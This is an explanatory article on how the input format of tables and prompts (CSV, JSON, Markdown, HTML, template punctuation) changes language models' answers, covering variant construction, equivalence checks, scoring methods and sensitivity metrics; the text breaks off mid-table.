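# How the format of the input changes a language model's answers, and what that says about understanding

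## What input format is and why it can change an answer

A large language model takes text as input and returns text. Much of what people now give these models comes from spreadsheets, databases or results tables in reports. A person or a program must first write such data out as text, and there are many ways to do that. The input format is the way given content appears in the text the model receives: its separators, notation, order and layout. Format sensitivity is a change in the model's answers, or in its accuracy over many questions, when only the input format changes.

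In 2023 Sclar and colleagues measured very large accuracy gaps between prompts that differed in little more than spacing and punctuation. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) reports large gaps between equivalent statements of the same problems for eight language models.

### Tokens and serialisation

Software cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, so the model doesn't work directly on letters or cells. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token is roughly four characters long. Capitalization and spacing can change the tokens, so "Red", "red" and "red" with a space in front of it can all be different ones. A tester who adds a space after every comma therefore changes what the model receives, even if no human reader would care.

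A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, whereas a table has rows and columns. Someone looking at a printed table sees at once that two numbers belong to the same column, because one is below the other. A sequence has no such vertical alignment. Serialisation turns structured data, such as a table, into one sequence of characters. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) treats it as a function δ that takes a table T and returns a string, for example row by row with a marker between cells. Many different functions can do this. The simplest test of format sensitivity keeps T fixed, changes δ, and checks whether the answer changes.

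Serialising a table turns its rows and columns into distances in the text. If the text runs row by row, the cells of a row stay together, but neighbours in a column end up a whole row apart, which is four cells in a four-column table and 64 in a 64-column one. Text that runs column by column has the opposite problem. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) calls this relational locality and tests it on three small models (two Qwen models with 3 billion parameters and Phi-3.5 Mini) with lookup questions about 256-cell tables. On the tallest tables, row-by-row text did better by 42 to 54 percentage points. On the widest, column-by-column text, with each header next to its values, did better by 35 to 59. The experiment does not identify a mechanism, and the models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the size of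 the gap may not carry over. But each comparison used the same table and question, so only the way the table was written out could have made the difference.

People have the same trouble when they have to listen to a table. WHATWG, which maintains the standard for HTML (the language of web pages), recommends that speech software announce the headers before each cell and let the listener move around the grid, instead of reading everything in source order.

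### One table in four notations

A staff list has columns for name, department and salary. Ana works in Sales and earns 41, Ben works in Legal and earns 52, and Chi works in Sales and earns 47. To find which department the best-paid person works in, a reader looks down the salary column for the largest number and then across Ben's row to the department, which is Legal.

Here is the list as CSV, short for comma-separated values:

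```
name,department,salary
Ana,Sales,41
Ben,Legal,52
Chi,Sales,47
```

*Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files* (Shafranovich, 2005) describes the convention of putting one record on each line, separating the fields with commas, and optionally listing the column names in a header line. Because the names appear only in the header, nothing on Ben's line marks 52 as a salary. A reader has to match 52, the third field, with "salary", the third name in the header.

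Markdown is a light markup for plain text, and Tian, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey, call it the most common way of serialising tables for language models:

```
| name | department | salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Sales | 41 |
| Ben | Legal | 52 |
| Chi | Sales | 47 |
```

The row of hyphens separates the header from the data, and the bars mark where each cell begins and ends, but matching 52 to "salary" still requires counting columns.

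JSON works differently. It is the usual format for passing data between web services, and Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines its basic unit, the object, as an unordered collection of name/value pairs:

```
[
  {"name": "Ana", "department": "Sales", "salary": 41},
  {"name": "Ben", "department": "Legal", "salary": 52},
  {"name": "Chi", "department": "Sales", "salary": 47}
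]
```

Now the word "salary" is right beside 52, so no one has to count columns. But the text is longer, with nine column labels where CSV has three, and the gap grows with every row. Deekeswar (2026), in *ONTO*, wrote out 1,000 synthetic sensor readings as JSON and got about 80,000 tokens. The paper, which aims to promote a rival notation, puts the repeated field names at 42,000 tokens in its breakdown but about 24,000 in a later estimate. On either figure, the names use more tokens than the values, which take about 14,000.

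Last, HTML:

```
<table>
  <tr><th>name</th><th>department</th><th>salary</th></tr>
  <tr><td>Ana</td><td>Sales</td><td>41</td></tr>
  <tr><td>Ben</td><td>Legal</td><td>52</td></tr>
  <tr><td>Chi</td><td>Sales</td><td>47</td></tr>
</table>
```

The tags mark where each row and cell begins and ends, and they separate header cells (`th`) from data cells (`td`). For this small table, that adds little beyond Markdown. The tags start to matter when a table has two levels of headers or a cell that spans several columns, because HTML can record both while Markdown flattens them, as *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) points out. In that paper's comparison, Markdown used 8 to 17% fewer tokens than HTML.

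The four versions have the same content for the question about the best-paid person, but converting between formats can lose information. In JSON the number 52 and the text "52" are different values, and CSV cannot distinguish them, as *JTON* (2026) notes. This hardly matters for salaries, but a program that guesses that a staff number such as 0052 is numeric will drop the leading zeros. Adding a space after a comma can also change the content of a CSV file, because under Shafranovich's description the space belongs to the next field. Bray's standard treats a space after a comma between two JSON values as insignificant.

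Two inputs in the same notation can still differ in format. A JSON table could also be written as one list per column, with all three names first, then all three departments, then the salaries. Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025), in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, observe that the JSON tables in published benchmarks vary greatly in structure, which makes results "on JSON" hard to compare.

### Notation, arrangement and schema

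Going from the CSV above to the JSON above is a notation change: the same cells in the same order, in another syntax.

An arrangement change keeps the cells and moves them. One could put Chi's row first, or the salary column before the department column, or turn the whole table on its side:

```
name,Ana,Ben,Chi
department,Sales,Legal,Sales
salary,41,52,47
```

Reordering the rows does not change who earns most, so it should not change the answer. Tian and colleagues explain that this is hard to guarantee because language models use position encoding, a component that gives the model each token's position in the sequence. A reordered table is therefore a different input. Some orders also make the answer easier to find. If the rows are sorted by salary, highest first, the answer is always in the first row.

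A schema change divides the same facts differently among tables and columns. The staff list could become two tables:

```
posts: name,department        pay: name,salary
       Ana,Sales                   Ana,41
       Ben,Legal                   Ben,52
       Chi,Sales                   Chi,47
```

With one table (call it `staff`), a query in SQL, the standard database language, can go straight to the answer:

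```
SELECT department FROM staff
ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1;
```

With two, the query has to join them on the name first:

```
SELECT posts.department
FROM posts JOIN pay ON posts.name = pay.name
ORDER BY pay.salary DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The split preserves the facts only because no two people share a name. If there were a second Ana, nobody could tell which salary belonged to which Ana. The second query is also harder to write, so when a model fails on it, a tester can't be sure whether the cause was the new format or the extra work. The cause is less ambiguous when the change is one of notation.

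The input format is separate from the output format that a prompt requests. A prompt can supply the staff list as CSV and ask for a JSON object, or supply JSON and ask for one word. Changing the output format may also change whether the model gets the answer right, and it certainly changes what the scoring program has to accept as correct. If researchers change both formats at once, they cannot separate the two effects.

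### Same information, different work

Wu and colleagues write that turning a table into a sequence often loses structural information, and Tian and colleagues say that this serialisation inherently destroys the structure. The second claim is too strong if "destroys" means that the information is gone, because any spreadsheet program can rebuild the staff table from the CSV. Serialisation does remove the layout that made the relations easy to see.

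Larkin and Simon (1987) drew this distinction in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, which examines how a diagram could be better than a set of sentences with the same content. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each one from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion a reader can draw easily and quickly from what either one states outright can be drawn just as easily and quickly from the other.

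Larkin and Simon admit that "easily" and "quickly" are not precise words. What the words mean depends on the operations available to the reader, so computational equivalence is always relative to a particular reader. The CSV and JSON versions of the staff list are effectively the same to a spreadsheet program, because it first parses either one into a grid. A language model on its own has no separate parser, so it works out which cell belongs to which column as part of the same computation that produces the answer. That part may not take the same amount of computation in every format.

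Larkin and Simon divide the work of solving a problem into search, recognition and inference. Searching a plain list means going through the items one by one, and the items needed for a single step may be far apart, while a diagram often puts them together. Recognition depends on whether the data appear in a form the reader already has a rule for. Inference hardly varied with the representation in their examples.

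The staff list requires the same inference in every format: 52 is the largest salary, so the person is Ben and the department is Legal. Recognising 52 as a salary requires counting commas in CSV but no counting in JSON. However, the JSON version is longer, so the model has more text to search for the largest salary. Neither format is easier in every respect, and there is no obvious way to predict which one a given model will handle better without testing it.

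Format affects human readers too. Larkin and Simon describe someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English fluently in Roman letters but has great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing both the language and the alphabet. *Same Task, Different Statement* cites psychological research, going back to the 1970s, in which people found problems with the same underlying structure much harder or easier depending on how they were presented.

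A bad representation can also be translated into a better one first, an option Larkin and Simon mention and then set aside. People given their verbal puzzle about pulleys drew a diagram of it. A reasoning model, which generates intermediate tokens before the visible answer, could similarly rewrite the CSV as labelled facts. That is a reason to expect such models to depend less on format than models that must answer at once, though only an experiment can show whether they do.

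### Surface and deep processing

Suppose a model receives the CSV and answers "Legal". It may have worked out who earns most and looked up that person's department. Or it may have taken the second field of the third line, because the answer appeared there in similar examples it had seen. Both methods give the right answer, but if we swap the last two rows, the first still gives "Legal" while the second gives "Sales".

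The first route is deep processing: recovering the content from the written form and answering from that content. The second is surface processing, which means producing an answer from features of the written form that have no bearing on what is correct. The terms come from research on students. Marton and Säljö, as Richardson recounts, described deep-level and surface-level processing in experiments in which students read academic texts and recalled them. The Economics Network, a British body that supports university teaching, puts the contrast as attention to "what is signified" against attention to the sign. (Other writers use similar words for other things. In *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) "shallow" describes the kind of meaning that the brain's language system builds by itself, with early models such as GPT-2 as the nearest machine example.)

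The researchers who studied students had two ways to find out which kind of processing the students had used. They could ask the students how they had gone about the reading, or they could look at the quality of what the students recalled and infer that "the student must have proceeded in this or that way" (*The Experience of Learning*). Most format tests on language models use the second method. The experimenter changes the format of the input, keeps the content the same, and infers from the answers how the model processed it.

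People disagree about what a model is responding to when its answer changes but the content of the input doesn't. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites work that treats such changes as a sign that the model relies on superficial patterns instead of reasoning. A model that picks the third line by habit will change its answer when the rows move, but so will a model that tries to work out the content and miscounts around the fortieth column.

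## Making versions of an input that differ only in format

That disagreement makes sense only if the content stayed the same. If a conversion drops a column or the last twenty rows, the missing data could explain a changed answer, so the change isn't evidence about how the model processes text. The first step in a format test is therefore to make the versions and show that their content is equivalent.

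### The FormatSpread grammar

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, which generates many formats for one prompt and estimates the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across them. It changes the template around the text (the labels in front of each field, and the punctuation and spacing between fields) but doesn't reformat tables.

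The smallest unit is a basic field. It has a descriptor d (such as "Question"), a function f that may change the descriptor's capitals, a separator s, and a slot for the text:

```
B1(d, s, f) = f(d) s {text}
```

With d = "Question", s = ": " and capitalization unchanged, this gives `Question: {text}`. A second rule, B2, joins several fields with the same string c between them. A third, B3, makes lists of options, labelling each option with a descriptor, a gap and an item number. The item number has a numbering style (A, 1, I) and a wrapper, such as round or square brackets. Two smaller rules cover text with no descriptor and a descriptor with no text.

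Take a multiple-choice question with two options. The grammar turns one format into another by making a different choice for each component:

| Component | First format | Second format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals in the descriptors | as written | all capitals |
| Separator after a label | colon and space | hyphen with spaces |
| Numbering style | letters | Roman numerals |
| Wrapper | round brackets | square brackets |
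| String between fields | two vertical bars | new line |

The first set of choices gives:

```
Question: {text} || Option (A): {text} || Option (B): {text} || Answer: {text}
```

The second gives:

```
QUESTION - {text}
OPTION [I] - {text}
OPTION [II] - {text}
ANSWER - {text}
```

Two formats count as equivalent if they combine equivalent parts using the same rules and the same descriptors (labels such as "Question"). Replacing "Question" with "Query" or putting the options before the question would produce a format that isn't equivalent. Only the descriptors change case, because a capital can change the meaning of the text in the slots, as with "Polish" and "polish".

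Further restrictions keep the formats natural. For example, if the fields share a line, no separator inside a field may contain a line break. Separators that match in the original format must also change together.

The full prompt is a few-shot prompt, with an instruction followed by some solved examples and then the question. The examples and the question share the same format. If the options change from A and B to I and II, FormatSpread also changes an instruction to answer A or B. A tester who edits templates by hand can easily forget to do this and write a prompt that contradicts itself.

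The grammar guarantees that descriptors and fields keep their order and wording, except for capitalization. It doesn't guarantee that people would read all the formats the same way, though that is a reasonable assumption. Sclar and colleagues concede that people would rarely choose some of the formats, such as those with a double colon after each label.

### Searching for the best and worst format

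Let m(pᵢ, D) be the model's accuracy on the question set D when every question is in format pᵢ. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest:

```
spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)
```

If three formats give 71%, 64% and 58%, the spread is 13 points.

Measuring this exactly is expensive. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, a tester would have to run the model 800,000 times, and most of the runs would go to middling formats that don't affect the spread. FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling instead, a standard way of finding the best of many options from noisy trials. For each format it keeps two counts: Nᵢ, the questions tried so far, and Sᵢ, the number answered correctly. It represents what these counts imply about the format's accuracy with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Each round has four steps:

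1. For every format, draw a random value θᵢ from Beta(αᵢ + Sᵢ, βᵢ + Nᵢ − Sᵢ).
2. Pick the format with the highest θᵢ.
3. Run the model on B questions that it has not yet had in that format, and count the correct answers, r.
4. Add r to that format's Sᵢ and B to its Nᵢ.

The constants α and β set the starting guess for each format's accuracy. Sclar and colleagues set β to 5 and α to 5x/(1 − x), with a minimum of 1.1, where x is the model's accuracy with the original format. The mean of the curve, α/(α + β), is then x. If the model gets 60% right with the original format, every format starts at Beta(7.5, 5). If the model then gets 14 of the first 20 questions right with one of these formats, that format's curve becomes Beta(21.5, 11), with a mean of 66%.

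A format with few trials has a wide curve, so the value drawn from it is sometimes high, and the format then gets another batch of questions. This almost never happens to a format that has done badly over many trials. Half the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. The search for the worst keeps the earlier counts but tests the format with the lowest θᵢ in each round.

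With 320 formats and 51,200 runs, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point. Dividing the runs equally among the formats gave an estimate that was off by 4 points, and upper confidence bound, another search method, was off by 11.

The simpler method of starting from one format and keeping whichever small changes help probably wouldn't work, because formats that differ slightly from a good one aren't usually good too. Sclar and colleagues took formats, changed one component and then another, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

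### What FormatSpread found in 2023

The models were LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all from 2022 and 2023. The 53 main tasks were classification or multiple choice, and the prompts contained one or five solved examples. With 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. In every LLaMA-2 setting, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the largest spread was 76 points. Bigger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

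A single change in format could greatly change accuracy. In one task, the model had to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Its accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after each label and 82.6% with a space instead. Random guessing would get 25%, so the colons pushed the model towards wrong answers. These scores were based on the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. When the researchers instead scored the text the model generated, accuracy was 61.2% with colons and 33.2% with spaces.

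Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. Going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of the tasks, so spreads are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of formats. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Those tests cost under $10 per task on average.

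The choice of format could also change which of two models looked better. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would put the other model ahead by at least 2. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Testers also couldn't adopt a single best format, because a format that beat another for LLaMA-2-7B also beat it for LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

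The sizes of these effects apply to the models of their time. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) reused the FormatSpread components on newer models. Over 10 tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On single tasks, the spread still reached 8 to 10 points for the two large models, neither of which is among the best models of December 2026.

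### Other ways of making variants

For tables and files, testers need methods that do more than alter a template. These differ in what they guarantee.

One way to make these versions is to generate every format from the same neutral record. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned each case, such as a medical exam question or a credit record, into an intermediate record, which a program then wrote out as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. Every file starts from the same values, and an error in one file can't pass into the next, as it could if someone converted CSV to JSON and then JSON to Markdown. But a format may be unable to hold everything in the record, which Zhang and colleagues list as a possible threat to their results. They also require files to look natural. Putting a whole case in one CSV cell would keep it closer to the plain text, but few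 people would upload such a file, so the fields have to go in separate cells.

Another method is to permute rows and columns. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) allow any reordering of the data rows and columns, as long as the header row stays first. Each value keeps its header and stays with the other values in its row, so the facts don't change. A table with 8 data rows and 8 columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, variants, and adding one row and one column raises that to about 130 billion. That is too many to test them all, so testers have to pick some at random or search for ones that the model gets wrong.

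Random shuffles average over the answer's positions, which can hide the reason for an error, so *FREB-TQA* (2024) moves the row or column with the answer to a chosen part of the table, such as the top, middle or bottom. *RobuT* (2023) reports that the people who wrote questions for existing table datasets favoured the first and last few rows, so a shuffle tends to move answers towards the middle. Comparing several shuffled versions with each other is therefore safer than comparing one of them with the original.

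Rewriting a table as prose makes it harder to guarantee that the content stays the same, because a person or program has to write the sentences. A program can check that "Ben", "Legal" and "52" all occur in a paragraph, but it can't easily check that 52 is still Ben's number. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) kept the content identical byte for byte across Markdown, plain text, prose and a table.

A tester can also generate several database schemas from one conceptual model, which describes the things in the data and how they relate without dividing them into tables. Each schema needs its own reference query because the correct query depends on how the facts are divided into tables, as with the one-table and two-table staff lists. All the reference queries should return the same answer.

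### How equivalence fails unnoticed

Most of the failures below leave a file that opens normally and looks right.

Default settings cause some of them. *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026) lists the output of pandas, a popular Python library for tables. By default, its CSV export of the staff list looks like this:

```
,name,department,salary
0,Ana,Sales,41
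1,Ben,Legal,52
2,Chi,Sales,47
```

There is now a fourth column, with no name, that the original never had. The default JSON export is organised by column (line breaks added here):

```
{"name": {"0": "Ana", "1": "Ben", "2": "Chi"},
 "department": {"0": "Sales", "1": "Legal", "2": "Sales"},
 "salary": {"0": 41, "1": 52, "2": 47}}
```

Someone who compares these two files and reports the effect of "CSV versus JSON" has changed the notation and the arrangement at once.

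Changing the format can also lose information about data types. The CSV problem with staff number 0052 extends to missing values. JSON can write a missing department as `null` and an empty one as `""`, but in CSV both usually become nothing between two commas. A question about how many people have no recorded department may then have two defensible answers. One variant can also contain more information than the rest. For example, a table written as SQL commands declares a type for every column, which a CSV file does not.

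Some questions depend on the order of the rows. Dong and colleagues removed the obvious ones, which ask for the first or last entry and made up about 1% of the questions in their benchmarks. Other cases are harder to spot, such as a column of running totals, which stops making sense after a shuffle. Ties are also a problem. If Chi also earned 52, a dataset might list Ben as the best-paid person only because Ben's row came first. A model that answers "Chi" after the shuffle would then be marked wrong, although its answer is equally correct.

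Transposing a table can make its header ambiguous. When the staff list is transposed, its first line is `name,Ana,Ben,Chi`. A program that follows the usual CSV convention will treat that line as the header and read a column called "Ana" containing "Sales" and 41. A person can tell that the table was transposed because Ana is obviously a name. In a table with years along one side and regions along the other, there may be no way to tell which side originally held the column names. In HTML, the tester can avoid the problem by marking the header cells.

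The same length limit can cut more rows from a table in one format than in another. Suppose a limit is just large enough for a 1,000-row table in Markdown. HTML needs more tokens, and at the ratio in *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, the HTML version would lose roughly the last 80 to 170 rows, making questions about those rows unanswerable only in HTML. Some serialisations shorten the table on purpose. *CORE-T* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to select which database tables a question needs, and gives that model only five randomly chosen rows from each table. This is sensible for choosing tables, but the five-row sample is not equivalent to the whole table.

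Changing the format sometimes changes other things too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes a variant called "format_change" which, for reasoning tasks, asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, so a better score may have little to do with format. *LTEM* (2026) compares table notations and keeps the prompt constant, except that it adds syntax guidance for some notations. The guidance may be necessary for a notation the model has never seen, but the comparison then includes its effect. In the evaluation tool lm-evaluation-harness, according to its *prompt formats* documentation, adding one line to a task's settings applies a different prompt format and also sets the output type and the scoring, so two runs may differ in more than the input.

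### Checking that variants are equivalent

The strictest check on a table is to convert each variant back and compare it with the original:

```
for table in tables:
    for write, read in formats:
        assert read(write(table)) == table
```

The comparison has to cover types as well as values. The `read` function should use only what is in the prompt. If the function for CSV gets the column types from a separate file, the test passes even though the model never receives those types. For an arrangement change, the program has to undo the rearrangement before comparing, which requires an identifier for each row. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) maps row identifiers back to the original table so that the rows a model names in a shuffled version can be matched with the right ones.

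A successful conversion only shows that a program written for the format can recover the content. The sideways staff list passes because the program was written to read a sideways list. To find out whether the text is clear to a reader who doesn't know how it was made, people have to read it.

Zhang and colleagues had two software engineering experts inspect 20 randomly chosen groups of files, and the experts found all 20 consistent. A sample of that size will reveal a fault that affects most conversions but can miss a rarer one. If one group in ten were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain no faulty groups about 12% of the time. The automatic check can run on every file, so it protects better against rare faults.

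The question reviewers are asked also matters. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three people rated whether pairs of reworded prompts asked for the same task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, and they agreed well (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper presents this as confirmation that the prompts were equivalent. But the agreement only makes the average more reliable, and 76 is low for inputs that are supposed to have identical content.

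Reworded or prose variants can't be converted back exactly, so researchers often use language models as a first filter. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), one model wrote new versions of a question and other models judged whether the meaning was the same. A further model then had to confirm that the original and the new version each followed from the other. Both directions are necessary because "Ben works in Legal" follows from "Ben works in Legal and earns 52", so a check in that direction alone would accept a variant that had lost the salary.

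For a test on tables or files, a reasonable checklist is:

1. Keep one master copy with a stated type for every value, and have a program write every variant from it.
2. Decide whether the test concerns notation, arrangement or schema, and change only that. Compare the complete prompts to make sure that the instruction, the solved examples and the requested output are otherwise the same.
3. Open one file per format and look for row numbers, missing headers and reversed orientation.
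4. Convert every notation and arrangement variant back to the master copy, using only information in the prompt. For a schema change, run the reference queries and compare their results.
5. Count the tokens in the final prompts. If any variant exceeds the limit, shorten the master copy and generate all the variants again.
6. Remove questions that depend on position, and recompute the correct answers from each variant to catch ties.
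7. Give two people a random sample of the variants without the originals. Ask them to point out the headers and answer the questions, and investigate every case in which the format changes their answer.
8. Publish the exact texts that the model received.

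## Scoring the answers and measuring the effect

Once the versions of an input are equivalent, a tester runs the model on all of them and decides which answers are right. A scoring program may reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it, and if that happens more often in one format than in another, the scoring error looks like format sensitivity. Even with perfect scoring, two formats will rarely get the same score, so the tester also needs to measure the difference and estimate how large it would be by chance.

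### Three ways to score an answer

Exact matching compares the model's answer with the correct one as strings of characters. Usually a program first extracts the likely answer, such as whatever follows "The answer is". For the question about the best-paid person, a strict matcher accepts "Legal" and rejects "Ben's department, Legal". Some programs ignore capitals and punctuation, or give partial credit for words in common. Partial credit can still penalize a correct answer for its wording, because "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the stored answer is "50 years".

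Log-likelihood ranking scores a multiple-choice question without having the model write an answer. The program looks up the probability the model assigns to each option label as the next token and takes the highest as the model's choice. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.02, "B" 0.05, and the other two labels 0.01 each. The program records B, but 91% of the probability is on other tokens, such as "The" at the start of a full sentence that might have ended with a different option. Ranking can therefore disagree with scoring the generated text. On the stereotype task in the FormatSpread experiments, prompts with colons did much worse than prompts with spaces when scored by probability, but better when scored on generated text.

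An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and checks whether the response matches the correct answer. It can accept "Fifty years" for "50 years" and find the chosen option at the end of a long explanation.

Strict matching can make a change in the form of a model's answers look like a loss of accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right from CSV and the same 80 right from JSON. It answers in one word when given CSV, but when given JSON it imitates the input in 30 of its correct answers and writes `{"department": "Legal"}`. A strict matcher scores CSV at 80% and JSON at 50%, so the tester reports that JSON lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points. In fact, the model found the right department equally often with both formats. Only the form of its answers changed, which may matter to a program that expects a single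 word.

### How much of the effect comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring of this kind produced much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Four were small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The templates differed in their instructions, option labels and way of asking for the answer, so they changed more than the input format. For example, one asked for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ended in "Response:".

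On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues compared log-likelihood ranking, which they could use only for the open models, with an LLM judge. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and instructed it to ignore any explanation and look only at the final answer. The most striking result was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood ranking, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

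The paper also states that Gemma-2's accuracy still varied by 0.17 with the judge, which is impossible if the standard deviation is 0.005. Twelve values with that standard deviation can span at most about 0.025, which happens when ten sit at the mean and the other two lie at equal distances on either side of it. The paper's table of results lists Gemma-2 at 0.9027 ± 0.0046, so 0.005 is the figure to use.

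Scoring also affected which models came out ahead. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))
```

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. The averages over all pairs of templates were:

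| Benchmark | Models compared | Log-likelihood or matching rules | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made rankings more stable on four of the five benchmarks, although they still changed a lot on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It made no difference on MATH, where the rule-based program simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether two of them were equal, so it could recognise a correct answer in another form without using a language model.

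The multiple-choice comparison changes both how the model answers and how the answer is scored, because log-likelihood ranking uses probabilities and the judge uses a written reply. Some of the fall from 0.28 to 0.005 may therefore come from letting the model write rather than from more lenient matching. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves for people who read its replies should still score the replies. The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, whose standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

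The same paper also has evidence that prompt sensitivity is not only a scoring problem. Three students graded the answers that one model per benchmark gave to 50 questions under each of the 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

Hua and colleagues describe 73% as notably high. The average score can stay nearly constant at that level, since answers that change from right to wrong can balance those that change from wrong to right. But 73% isn't very reassuring to someone who asks one question once. The figure also varied from 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to 52% on GPQA Diamond. Grading mistakes can't explain much of the GPQA result, because the graders agreed closely with one another and with the judge. Gemma-2, the model tested there, may have been guessing on many of the questions, and almost any change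 to a prompt can alter a guess.

### Judges are sensitive to their own prompts

If a judge is used to discount differences in answer style, the measurement depends partly on how reliable the judge is. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as judges on 880 items. The judges had to decide whether a statement was true, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, or choose the better of two responses. Each item came with two differently worded instructions, and each judge received each instruction twice. The repeats showed how often a judge gave different answers to the same prompt.

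Rewording the instruction lowered agreement more than repeating it did. The additional loss was 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for the choice between responses and 3.4 for relevance. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss they counted as meaningful. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale. When they reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points.

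The judge has no correct answer to compare with in any of these tasks, which probably makes them harder than checking whether "Legal" matches "Legal". The judge in the study by Hua and colleagues did well on that easier job, agreeing closely with the majority of the human graders (0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect). Switching to GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed most results. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose apparent sensitivity to the template was four times as large when it judged its own answers (a standard deviation of 0.020 across templates) as when GPT-4o-mini judged them (0.005).

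If a language model judges the answers in a format test, it should have one fixed prompt and shouldn't see which input format the tested model received. Someone should also grade a sample of answers from each format by hand, because a difference in the judge's error rate between CSV and JSON would bias the result, even if its overall error rate is low. If the correct answers are single table cells, a program that standardises numbers, dates and capitals may be enough to grade them.

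### Spread, flips and variance

The scores form a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each of the n questions and a column for each of the k formats. The entry Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answered question i correctly in format j, and 0 if it didn't. The average of column j, aⱼ, is the model's accuracy in that format. The average of row i, pᵢ, is the share of formats in which the model got question i right.

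The spread, max aⱼ − min aⱼ, depends only on the columns.

A flip is one question answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, so the flip rate depends on the rows:

```
flip rate = (number of questions with 0 < pᵢ < 1) / n
```

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study led by researchers at Meta, use a third measure. They divide the variance of all the ones and zeros into a part that comes from the difficulty of the questions and a part that comes from changes to the prompt. With p̄ as the average of the whole grid:

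```
Var(Y)   = V_item + V_prompt = p̄(1 − p̄)

V_item   = average over questions of (pᵢ − p̄)²
V_prompt = average over questions of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

brittleness score = V_prompt / Var(Y)
```

V_item is large if some questions are easy in every format and others are hard in every format. V_prompt is large if the model often gets the same question right in some formats and wrong in others.

Here is a grid with four questions and four formats:

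| Question | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p̄)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
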